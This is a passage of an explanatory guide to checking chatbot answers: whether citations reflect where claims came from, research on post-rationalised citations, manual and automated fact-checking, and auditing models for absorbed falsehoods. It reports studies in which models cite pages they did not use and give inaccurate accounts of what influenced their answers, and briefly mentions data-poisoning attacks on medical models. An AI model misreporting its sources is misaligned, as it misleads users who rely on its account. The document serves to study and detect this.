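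Gemini has also had a button that compared statements in an answer with the results of a Google search. Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, a help page from 2024, explains that green highlighting meant the search had found similar content. Orange meant that it had found either different content or nothing relevant, so users could not tell from the color alone whether the search had contradicted a statement. Statements without highlighting had not passed any check.

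Google warned that the linked page was not necessarily one Gemini had used to write the answer. The button searched the rest of the web for similar statements, so it could highlight a true statement in green even if the answer's own citation was useless, and it could also highlight a popular myth. Google's newer help page on sources no longer mentions the button.

Asking the chatbot how it chose its sources is less reliable. Google says in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources. Asking for the exact sentence that supports the claim is more useful, because the user can then search the page for that sentence.

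### When the page is wrong too

A link to the blog that gives 450°F would pass every check except the one on the page's reliability. The method Xu and colleagues used would count the claim as clearly supported, because it measures whether an overview matches its sources, not whether the sources are right.

False claims that a model absorbed from the web are especially likely to pass a citation check, because many of the pages that made them may still be online. A search can find one of these pages, which the chatbot can then cite as real support for the false claim. By contrast, when a chatbot makes up a birthday for an obscure politician, probably no page gives the same date, so looking for a source exposes the mistake.

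More citations don't necessarily help, because websites copy from one another. If five blogs copied their cake recipe from the same source, which mistakenly gave the oven temperature as 450°F, a chatbot could cite all five in support of that temperature.

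## Whether the answer came from the page it cites

A chatbot may not have gotten a claim from the page it cites, even if the claim appears there. The model may have answered from parametric memory and then attached a page containing the same claim. This does little harm when the claim is true. But suppose a model has absorbed the false 450°F claim, and its search returns nine recipes that use 350°F and one blog that uses 450°F. The model can write 450°F from memory and cite the blog. A reader who checks the citation will find 450°F there but won't learn about the nine recipes that use 350°F.

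Models seem to favour pages that match their memory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites earlier studies that found this when models were given conflicting passages. A model can also repeat an absorbed claim after the blog has dropped out of the search results, citing another page or none.

### Correct and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the cited page supports the statement, and faithful if the page also helped to produce it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, for answers written with retrieved pages (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). They call it post-rationalisation when a model answers from memory and then finds a page to fit the answer.

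Their example is a question about the capital of Germany. One retrieved page gives Berlin as the capital, and another is about Berlin's night-life. A model that cites the first page may have taken the answer from that page or from its training, and the reader sees the same text either way. A model that cites the night-life page has probably just matched the word "Berlin".

To test for this, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, which the company Cohere had trained to answer with citations. They gave it real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. Then they copied a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of a different passage and asked again. The phrase on its own doesn't support the answer, so if the model cites it there, the model is probably just matching words.

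Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases when the passage came from a random document. It did so in 57 percent of cases when the passage was relevant but the model had ignored it before, and in 55 percent when the model had already cited it for something else. These figures come from one model under conditions meant to provoke the fault, so they are a poor estimate of how often it happens in everyday use.

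Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and added a control. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

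As a control, the researchers ran the same passages without the planted words. This mattered a great deal for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited those passages somewhere in its answer 79 to 90 percent of the time with the planted words and every time without them, because the researchers had chosen passages it already cited. The high rate therefore doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations. This casts some doubt on the 55 percent that Wallat and colleagues reported for such passages without a control.

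The control rate was zero for passages the model had ignored, so the planted words account for the whole effect. On three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, the model moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of claims, which Khan and Bhuyan summarize as roughly one citation in seven. The rate was only 2.9 percent on questions with ordinary web pages, so no single figure describes the model.

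They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven percentage points. The result makes sense because an agent that answers correctly but cites the wrong page still earns the full reward. However, these agents normally run their own searches, and in this test they all received the same five passages.

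Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage might only be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words are in it. The model may also have taken the answer from the Ledger article and named the wrong page, in which case it didn't rely on memory.

Examining a model's internal workings helps explain how it can cite a page that its answer didn't come from. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) studies Llama-3.1-8B, another small open-weight model. The researchers asked it the same question with a relevant page and with an irrelevant one. They then copied its activations, the numbers it computes internally, from one run into the other to see which ones changed its tendency to add a citation.

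Whether the model cited the page depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as Uganda, also appeared there. The activations at the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected. They conclude that the model can determine whether to cite in parallel with producing the answer, rather than citing because it found the answer on the page. Each question concerned a single fact, so the process may differ for longer answers.

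### Changing a fact in the retrieved pages

To find out whether an answer came from memory, researchers can change the fact on the page and see whether the answer changes. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, call this counterfactual value substitution. They had a model answer a factual question from five retrieved passages. They then took a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again.

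If the model now gives the false value, it has used the passages. If it repeats the original value, it must have drawn on memory, because the passages no longer contain it. The researchers left out questions that themselves contained the value, and discarded most answers that gave both values or neither.

In one case, researchers changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866 in the passages given to Qwen2.5-7B. The model still answered 1037, the correct year, and cited two of the passages. In another case, they changed the first iPhone's release year to 1967, and the model answered that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967. The second answer is absurd, but its citation correctly shows where the date came from.

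The researchers tested six models with 800 questions each:

| Model | Share of claims from memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% |

The number in each model's name is its approximate parameter count in billions. Within the Qwen family, larger models relied on memory more often, probably because they have memorized more. The two smallest models clearly differ from the largest, but the order of those in between is less certain. Llama's rate was almost twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size, so size isn't the only influence.

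The rates also depend on how far the researchers moved the date. The table comes from changes of 18 to 40 years:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model should reject a claim that the iPhone existed in the nineteenth century, however it used the original page. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe their measurement as resistance to contradicting evidence, and think the smallest change comes closest to measuring whether the answer came from the page.

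The method can also err in the other direction. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the original values from memory. For 191 of these, it followed the altered passage, so the researchers counted them as coming from the page. But when the page and the model's memory agreed, as they did in the first answer, either could have supplied the value. The experiment shows which source the model follows when the two disagree, and that is only indirect evidence about which it used when they agreed.

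Small oversights can badly distort the results. At first the researchers changed only the body of each passage, so a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" still revealed the year. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 percent.

In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave the altered value but added that the source seemed to be wrong, which is more useful than choosing a value without comment. When the passages dated the last season of *Jersey Shore* to 2029, it repeated the date with a warning that this could be an error. The smaller models almost never did this.

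All six models are small and open, with at most 14 billion parameters. Evidence from Jeripity Venkata suggests that the big commercial chatbots rely less on memory than these models do, contrary to what the Qwen figures might lead readers to expect. He gave commercial models a sentence containing a false answer and then asked the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all adopted the false answer about 98 to 99 percent of the time, and did so almost as often for well-known facts as for obscure ones.

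A single blunt sentence is harder to overlook than a date in five long passages, so the two experiments aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that a commercial chatbot given one clear page will usually follow it. An absorbed claim is probably more dangerous when the search results disagree and the model can choose among them.

### Why automatic checkers miss it

The citations don't show which claims came from the model's memory. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100 percent of the claims from memory had a citation, compared with 93 to 98 percent of the claims from the passages.

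Abbas and colleagues tested whether an automatic support checker, similar to those researchers used on Google's summaries, gave lower scores to claims that came from memory. On the claims from all six models, its AUROC ranged from 0.45 to 0.55, which is no better than guessing. Three other checkers did no better overall.

The researchers explain this by how post-rationalisation works. A model that answers from memory picks a page that agrees with its answer, so the page does support the claim. This explanation is complete for ordinary use, where even a perfect checker would fail for the same reason.

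It doesn't fully explain the experiment, though. The researchers had removed the original value from every passage, so no passage that Qwen2.5-7B cited for a claim from memory contained the value it gave. A good checker should have scored a passage with 1866 as not supporting 1037. Instead, the checker gave the claims from memory slightly higher support scores on average than the others. Its scores may have reflected the shared subject and not the date. A person who looked for the year on the page would have caught the mismatch.

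### What a better detector would be worth

The most successful detectors, with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages. If the model already predicts "1037" without them, the answer is more likely to come from memory. These detectors need the model's internal probabilities, which a chatbot's users don't see. The researchers also gave them an unrealistic advantage by specifying which value to examine. When the detector had to find the suspicious number itself, its AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

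Even the better figure is of limited use when most claims come from the page. Suppose 82 of 1,000 cited claims come from memory, which is the rate for Qwen2.5-7B. A detector catches 70 percent of them and wrongly flags 25 percent of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 57 | 25 | 82 |
| From the page | 230 | 688 | 918 |
| Total | 287 | 713 | 1,000 |

Only about 57 of the 287 flags are right, or one in five. Whether that is good enough depends on the cost of each kind of error. If missing a claim from memory is *c* times as bad as raising a false alarm, flags are worthwhile when the share that are right is greater than

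1 / (1 + c)

If one flag in five is right, *c* has to be more than about 4. If both errors are equally bad, more than half the flags must be right, but the best of the six models in the experiment reached only 45 percent, even at its best setting.

A correct flag also means only that the answer came from memory, not that the claim is false. Most of what a model remembers about common subjects is true, so someone looking for absorbed false claims would have to check both the 57 correctly flagged claims and the 230 false alarms against other sources.

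Abbas and colleagues trace the difficulty to the way a model usually follows the page even when it has already learned the fact. Having learned a fact does make a model more likely to answer from memory. Of the claims that Qwen2.5-7B could have made without the passages, 13.2 percent came from memory, compared with 2.9 percent of the others. A detector that recognises facts the model has learned will therefore raise many false alarms.

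### Asking the chatbot what it relied on

A chatbot's choice between two good pages to cite is partly arbitrary, though users may take its citations as a record of what it used. Selvam and Ghosh (2026, *CITECHOICE*) had GPT-5.4 answer questions from real search results that included at least two pages supporting the same fact. They presented one page either as continuous prose or with headings and lists, keeping the facts the same. On average, the page received half a citation more per answer when it had headings and lists.

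In one example, two pages gave the rule that a passport must be valid for six months. The model never cited the first page when it was written in prose, but cited it three or four times when it had headings and lists. When the researchers reran part of the experiment unchanged, 15 percent of the model's decisions about whether to cite a page came out differently. So a missing citation is weak evidence that the model ignored a page, and several citations don't show that it relied on the page heavily.

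A user could instead ask the chatbot what its answer depended on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested how accurate such reports are. They gave models a question with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on. They then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. If the model had given the suggested answer but repeated it at most once without the suggestion, they counted the suggestion as influential. If it gave that answer at least three of the four times, they counted the suggestion as having made no difference.

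The researchers scored the reports by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions that the model credited and the share of the others that it rightly left out. Guessing scores 0.5, and the eleven commercial models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Claude Opus 5.5 credited only 10 percent of the suggestions that had changed its answer, and GPT-6.1-sol credited 17 percent. GPT-5.5 credited 55 percent of the suggestions that had changed its answer, but also 23 percent of those that had made no difference.

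To make the models' reports more accurate, the researchers trained each model on its own answers, with the final line corrected to match what the repeated questions had shown. For user suggestions, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86. But across suggestions and five other kinds of supplied information, it still made errors in 339 of 2,121 responses (16 percent). It failed to credit 197 of the 637 pieces of information that had influenced it (31 percent) and wrongly credited 142 of the 1,484 that had not (10 percent).

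One of these errors was about the television series *Dallas*. Without a suggestion, the model always answered correctly that Patrick Duffy played Bobby Ewing. When a user suggested J.R. Ewing, it switched to that answer and reported that it had not relied on anything.

With passages, the original model had the opposite problem and often credited ones that hadn't influenced its answer. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on science questions with passages written to argue for a wrong answer. Before training, the model credited the passage in 98 percent of cases where it had influenced the answer and in 65 percent of cases where it hadn't. Training reduced the second figure to between 21 and 38 percent. The researchers did not run this test on the commercial models, so those models' low rates of credit for user suggestions may not carry over to web pages. Until someone tests that, there is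 little reason to rely on a chatbot's account of which page it used.

### Tests a user can run

The simplest test is to ask again in a new chat with search turned off. If the answer changes, the pages probably made the difference, unless the chatbot is confabulating. If the answer is still 450°F, the model could have used the blog the first time, but it can make the same error without the blog.

A user can also supply a document and ask a question that it answers differently from common belief. For a cake, this could be a genuine recipe that bakes slowly at 300°F, or an ordinary recipe with the temperature changed to 300°F. The user pastes the recipe into a new chat with search off and asks what temperature it uses. An answer of 300°F comes from the document. An answer of 350°F suggests that the model used common knowledge instead, and 450°F suggests that it used a false claim it had absorbed.

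Anyone who edits a document for this purpose should change the value everywhere, including in headings and conversions to Celsius. A modest change works better than an implausible one, which the model might reasonably reject.

The wording and order of the questions also affect how often a model follows the document. When Jeripity Venkata let the models give their own answer before showing them the contradicting sentence, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it only about 84 to 85 percent of the time, and about 71 percent of the time for the best-known facts. When told to use only the document, every model followed it 100 percent of the time. That instruction suits someone who wants an answer from the document, but it makes the test too easy. When told to use their own knowledge, the three commercial models followed the document only 6 to 12 percent of the time, so this wording can reveal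 what a model remembers even when a page contradicts it.

A wrong answer doesn't always come from memory. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in Wikipedia passages on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, with invented ones. Nine recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did worse on reasoning questions whose answers depended on the changed details, in some cases by more than 15 percentage points. But they rarely gave the real answer from the original passage. If a chatbot answers 325°F when the recipe gives 300°F, it has more likely misread the recipe or reasoned incorrectly than recalled the number from memory.

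Passing the document test shows that a chatbot can follow a page that contradicts common belief, but it doesn't show that an earlier answer came from the page it cited. Commercial chatbots will usually pass. If an answer already has citations and the chatbot lists the pages it retrieved, it may be more useful to open some that the answer didn't cite. In the example with ten search results, any of the other nine would have shown the reader a recipe that uses 350°F.

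## Checking a claim outside the chatbot

Users who open pages that an answer didn't cite are still relying on the chatbot's search to pick those pages. They can avoid this by looking for evidence themselves. If a model has absorbed the 450°F claim, everything it writes about cakes may agree with that figure, but old cookbooks will still give 350°F.

### The procedure

1. Split the answer into atomic claims. Word each one so that someone who hasn't seen the answer could check it, with names in place of "it" and "they", and with the place and date. "Calling one is free" becomes "Calling an ambulance in Japan was free in February 2026".
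2. Pick the claims that matter and could be wrong. These usually include the direct answer to the question, anything the user will act on, and any surprising number or quotation.
3. Find the original source, meaning whoever first had the information. For a quotation this is the recording or transcript, and for a research finding it is the study.
4. Read what others say about that source. A website's description of itself is poor evidence, so leave the site and search for its name. Teachers call this lateral reading.
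5. Count only sources that don't copy one another. Identical wording, the same odd figure or the same photograph suggests a common origin. Ten articles based on one press release count as one source.

Readers can skip most of the checking if they check only the claims that directly answer their question. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) split 170 chatbot answers into claims and paid three professional annotators to check each one. The questions came from misleading posts on Japanese social media. The answers contained about 11 claims each on average, but only a quarter of all the claims directly answered the question.

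Of the claims that the annotators could settle, 21 percent were false. The answers came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current chatbots probably do better. The answers to 46 percent of the questions can change over time, so a reliable page from three years ago may support a claim that has since become false.

Once someone has found the right passage, the verdict is usually clear. Niwa and colleagues gave two more people 50 of the claims and the passages behind the original verdicts. Both people reached the same verdict as the original for 94 percent of the claims.

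Judging a long answer without looking things up is harder. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared human annotators with AI judges that could use checking tools. On long factual answers, the AI judges agreed with the reference verdicts more often than the human annotators did. The paper suggests that time limits and fatigue affected the annotators, and cites earlier work in which an assertive tone skewed how many errors people noticed. Both are reasons to check a few claims properly rather than rely on an impression of the whole answer.

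### When to stop, and when to ask an expert

A check can end when the original source settles the matter or, if little is at stake, when two independent sources agree.

Some checks end without a verdict. The annotators in the Japanese study had an average of more than nine candidate pages per claim, all from sites that met the researchers' standards, and still could not settle 29 percent of the claims. A broader search might have settled some of these, since the researchers had excluded PDF files and fact-checking sites. A user who has looked in the obvious places and found nothing should treat the claim as unverified rather than accept the chatbot's answer.

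Asking an expert is worthwhile when good sources conflict, when the evidence takes training to interpret, or when the facts aren't public. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent with web search check articles that language models had invented. Some of the false claims cited real institutions and government agencies, and the agent could not resolve them without an expert or non-public data. Asking a pharmacist about the dose of a medicine is quicker than a long search, and the pharmacist can also ask what else the person is taking.

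### The magazine report that never existed

One question in the NPR test was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France in 2025 had stayed there illegally. According to Huo, Meta AI answered that the claim came from a 2025 report by the French magazine *Le Point* and described the report's supposed findings. The magazine had published no such report. The claim came from a fake *Le Point* video that Russian state media and a network of pro-Russian websites had spread.

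The answer contains at least two claims to check: that *Le Point* published the report, and that the soldiers stayed in France. The first is much easier to check, and if it is false, the second has no support.

Looking for the original source exposes the mistake. For *No, over 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers didn’t desert after being sent to France* (2026), fact-checkers at Gwara Media, a newsroom in Kharkiv, searched the magazine's website and its pages on X, Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. They found neither the video nor an investigation like the one it described. They also noticed that the video's captions were in English, while the magazine's own videos have French captions.

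The video could easily have fooled someone who looked at nothing else, because it had *Le Point*'s logo in the corner and ended with the names of two people credited with making it. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, found the same logo and the same two names in another fake *Le Point* video. A logo is easy to copy, so it is more useful to check whether the video appears on the magazine's own channels.

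Searching for the claim itself would have been less helpful. Gwara Media lists eight Russian and Belarusian outlets that repeated the story, including the Pravda network's English site, Izvestia and Sputnik Belarus. A reader who counted them separately would have found eight sources for a claim that came from one video. If a chatbot had cited any of them, the cited page would have supported the claim.

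The numbers were also implausible. According to the video, a third of the soldiers sent to France for treatment in 2025 had refused to return, and more than 20,000 were still there. France would then have had to treat at least 60,000 Ukrainian soldiers in a year. Ukraine's health ministry told Gwara Media that France had treated 239 Ukrainian patients in four years, including civilians. The ministry is part of a government at war and has an interest in denying mass desertion, so its figure shouldn't settle the question alone. However, anyone can check the magazine's website without relying on the ministry.

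Meta AI did add that it couldn't find official confirmation from France or Ukraine, but it first said so in the sixth paragraph, under a heading about caveats, after crediting the story to a respectable magazine. Someone who read only the opening would have missed the caveat.

### Automated checkers that search the web

Software can do much of the same procedure. A search-based checker splits an answer into atomic claims, turns each one into a search query, and collects passages from the results. A language model then labels each claim as supported, refuted or unresolved.

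Niwa and colleagues measured how much the evidence helps by giving six models different amounts of it and testing them on the claims their annotators had checked. They scored the models with macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one score for each of the three labels and then averages the three scores. A perfect checker scores 1, and random labels score about 0.31.

| Evidence given to the model | Four small open models | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
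|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44–0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| The passage that settles the claim | 0.69–0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| A long extract from the page containing it | 0.57–0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.46–0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Every model did much better when given the right passage. The small models lost much of this benefit when they had to choose among several pages, while the two commercial models did almost as well with ten extracts as with one. Even the test in the last row was easier than a real search, because the researchers always included the deciding passage among the extracts.

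All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. Claude Sonnet 5, working from the long extract, was 67 percent accurate on the direct answers and 77 percent accurate on the supplementary claims. A checker's average score can therefore overstate how useful it is, since users care most about the direct answer.

The open models also tended to treat the rest of a chatbot's answer as evidence. When the researchers added the question and full answer to the prompt, the share of claims one model labelled as supported rose from 54 to 93 percent, even though they had instructed it to judge only the claim. The commercial models were much less affected. It is still safer to give a second chatbot only the claim being checked, without the surrounding answer.

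### Where these checkers go wrong

A checker may fail to find the right evidence, or it may find the evidence and misjudge it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) separated these two errors by tracing the evidence from the stored collection to the verdict. In one set of tests, a single search retrieved all the evidence for 226 of 228 claims. The checker still made 62 errors, 56 of them when it had the complete evidence.

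Better searching would have done little for the first set of claims, but the pattern was different for AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web. In 37 of the AVeriTeC errors, the evidence wasn't in the stored collection, and in another 28 the search missed it. Only 20 occurred after the search had found all the reference pages, so better judgement would have done little for most of the errors.

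Poor evidence can be worse than none. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that replacing the passages a system had retrieved with the right ones raised accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. On a set of climate claims, a model did worse with the retrieved passages than with the claim alone, and so did a leading commercial model. One of the main causes was that the claims' informal language didn't match the wording of the sources. People searching by hand have the same problem, and learning the technical term first and searching for that often helps.

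Even the human verdicts used to grade such tests are uncertain. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students judged the same 200 claims and agreed on only 73 percent. A small model, GPT-5 nano, agreed with each of them about 77 percent of the time. So when a checker disagrees with a human verdict, the checker isn't necessarily wrong.

### What a check costs

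Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for all three annotators. At 11.3 claims per answer, a full check of one answer costs about $85. Few people would pay that to check a recipe, so most answers will get a partial or automated check.

Automated checking avoids the cost of annotators, but Huang and colleagues found that checking an invented article with their agent cost 3 to 169 times as much as generating it. Checking every conversation this way would therefore be expensive for a company that handles millions a day.

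Simpler tools are sometimes good enough. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared ways of checking whether academic references are genuine. A single call to a language model cost a few cents per reference, and agents that used tools cost two to five times as much without a matching improvement. Rule-based programs cost a fraction of a cent, and one of them did about as well as the better language models. But looking up a reference is a narrow task, and these programs can't check whether the article supports the claim.

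### Checking against a medical database

A checker can also compare claims with a fixed reference database. One kind, a knowledge graph, stores relationships between pairs of terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues used one to screen the output of medical language models. The screen doesn't depend on the model's memory, so a false claim is no harder to catch when the model repeats it every time than when it appears once.

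It caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content, which is its recall. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and the F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The abstract gives an F1 of 85.7 percent. Solving for precision gives

precision = (F1 × recall) / (2 × recall − F1)

= (0.857 × 0.919) / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.803

or about 80 percent. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* puts it at 81.3 percent, but with the same recall that would make the F1 score 86.3 percent, so the lower figure is more likely to be right.

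Precision depends on how common harmful statements are. Suppose that half the statements in the test were harmful. A precision of 80 percent then means that the screen wrongly flagged about 22.6 percent of the sound ones. With those error rates, it would do much worse on 10,000 statements from a model that is usually right:

| Harmful statements among 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
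|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,595 | 1,128 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 919 | 2,031 | 31% |
| 100 | 92 | 2,234 | 4% |
| 10 | 9 | 2,255 | 0.4% |

The result depends on the assumption about the test. If only a fifth of the test's statements were harmful, the false alarm rate would be 5.6 percent. In the row with 100 harmful statements, 14 percent of flags would then be correct, so most would still be wrong.

The screen is more useful for clearing statements than for identifying harmful ones. In the same row, it would pass about 7,670 statements, only 8 of them harmful. A statement that passes therefore has about a 0.1 percent chance of being harmful, compared with 1 percent before the check. A hospital could send the flagged statements to a pharmacist or a slower checker, if it had the capacity to review more than 2,000 false alarms.

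A database can check only the relationships it contains. It may flag a new treatment because nobody has added it yet, and a medical database can't check an oven temperature.

False claims are rare enough in practice that a checker's occasional mistakes can make up a large share of the claims it flags. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon used Google Search to check 5,477 factual claims that it and three other recent models had made while judging whether people or AI had written some peer reviews. It labelled 161 of them (2.9 percent) as contradicted. If it wrongly gave that label to just 1.5 percent of the true claims, about 80 of the 161, or half, would be false alarms.

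### When the outside sources fail too

In a data void, a search may find only unreliable pages, or nothing at all.

*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) studied two language models that could use tools to check their answers. One of them, a Qwen model, made unsupported claims in 33 of 512 cases. It corrected all 33 when the researchers showed it evidence against the claims, but none when the check returned no information. An automated checker in a data void may therefore leave a false claim uncorrected, and a user may mistake that for confirmation.

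Chatbots also write some of the pages that a search finds. If the blogger who recommends 450°F got the figure from a chatbot, anyone who checks that chatbot's answer against the blog is consulting the same model twice. Such pages take much less effort to produce than to check. Polished writing and references to real agencies don't show that a person checked anything. Sources that predate chatbots are safer, as are pages that describe work the writer did, such as baking the cake at several temperatures.

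Repetition can mislead software as well as people, because a checker that counts pages will also count copies. *GauntletScore* (2026) describes a checker that counts evidence with a shared origin only once and accepts a contradiction only when two independent readers agree. It scored 79.5 on a public test of checking claims against documents, about level with the best published system. But the test supplies the document for each claim, so the score is only weak evidence of how well the checker would recognise copies on the open web.

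The checker may also have absorbed the same false claim as the chatbot. In the peer-review study, Gemini 4 Argon had written almost a third of the candidate claims for checking. If it had absorbed a false claim, it might write that claim and later accept it when checking. Letting the checker search the web reduces this risk, since models usually follow clear evidence, but the checker's memory could still decide the verdict when the pages disagree. A checker from another company is a better choice, although different companies' models share some of their errors. Users can protect themselves best by reading the source passage the verdict is based on.

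### Starting with a chatbot or a search engine

Caulfield, who recommends asking for a "second whack", now prefers to start with a chatbot or Google's AI Mode when he needs new sources outside his own field. He can then judge those sources for himself.

He told Huo that chatbots can find sources in other languages. In some cases, the only article debunking a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and the chatbot found and summarised it for him. Someone using a search engine in English would probably have missed it. Chatbots also sometimes comment on where a claim came from. When researchers in the NPR test asked how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT warned that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts.

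The NPR test supports his view, since the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The scoring was also generous to the search engines, which passed if the first page of results had one relevant link that didn't uncritically repeat the false story, even though a user might have clicked on a different link. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the group's failure rate on Russian stories. The test also used only 15 stories, all of which NewsGuard had already investigated, so the chatbots may do less well on claims nobody has checked.

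Search engines now show AI-generated answers too. Google showed an AI summary for 27 of the 30 questions. Overall, the AI summaries failed to challenge false stories more often than ordinary search results did, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk them most of the time. It is therefore safer to scroll past the summary to the links.

A chatbot's account of its sources is not reliable either. *GauntletScore* cites an October 2026 test in which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI hallucinated at rates of 6.5 to 19.2 percent when summarising documents they had been given.

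Caulfield's approach makes most sense for an unfamiliar subject, where the user doesn't yet know the technical terms or which organisations to trust. Asking the chatbot where a claim first appeared and who disputes it is better than asking whether the claim is true, because the answer then contains names and links to follow up. When the original source is obvious, as it was with *Le Point*, the user can go straight to its website without using a chatbot or search engine.

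## Testing a model for a suspected false claim and tracing its source

Once outside sources have shown a claim to be false, auditors may want to know whether a model has absorbed it and which training documents it came from. With access to the model, they can often determine whether it treats the claim as true. Finding the source is much harder, partly because few people outside the developer can see the training data, and partly because a common falsehood may come from thousands of pages.

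### What access each test needs

An auditor with nothing but a chat window can still turn off search, ask about the oven temperature hundreds of times and count the answers. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) points out that, in theory, enough repeated answers reveal roughly what probability a closed model gives to each one. Other tests need more access:

| What the auditor has | What it allows | Who has it |
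|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Repeated and reworded questions | Anyone |
| Weights | Exact probabilities and truth probes | The developer, or anyone if the weights are open |
| Earlier versions | Finding out when the false answer appeared | The developer, or anyone for a few open models |
| Training data | Searching for pages that make the claim | The developer, or anyone for a few open models |
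| Weights and training data | Estimating each document's influence | The developer, or anyone for a few open models |
| Training data and a lot of computing power | Retraining without the suspect pages | The developer, or well-funded outsiders for small open models |

Anyone can download the weights of Llama and Qwen, but not the full text they were trained on. OLMo, the model that Chang and colleagues used, comes with its training data and many versions saved during training. An auditor could measure the probability that each version assigns to "450°F". If the probability jumps between two versions, the auditor needs to search only the text that the model was trained on between them.

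Outsiders have no access to the weights or training data of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but the European Commission can now demand some. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2, 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also require technical documents and, where necessary, access to a model for an evaluation, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

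The European Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers. But these powers exist to enforce the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and a model that gives a wrong oven temperature probably doesn't violate it. They also don't let researchers or newspapers inspect a model.

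### What the EU's training-data summaries disclose

The AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training. These summaries are unlikely to help an outside auditor much with a particular claim.

The law calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", according to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, such as copyright and data protection. The European Commission's template is a six-page form with three parts. The first identifies the developer and the model, and gives the broad types of training data. The second lists the data sources, divided into public datasets, private datasets, text collected from websites, users' data, synthetic data and other sources. The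 third covers how the developer handled copyright holders' objections and removed illegal content. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls this a "common minimal baseline".

An auditor could learn from a completed form that a model's training data included crawled web pages or synthetic text, but not which pages recommended 450°F. Even with a complete list of websites, the auditor would still have most of the tracing to do, because copies of a claim often appear on unexpected sites, as Waight and colleagues found with Chinese state propaganda.

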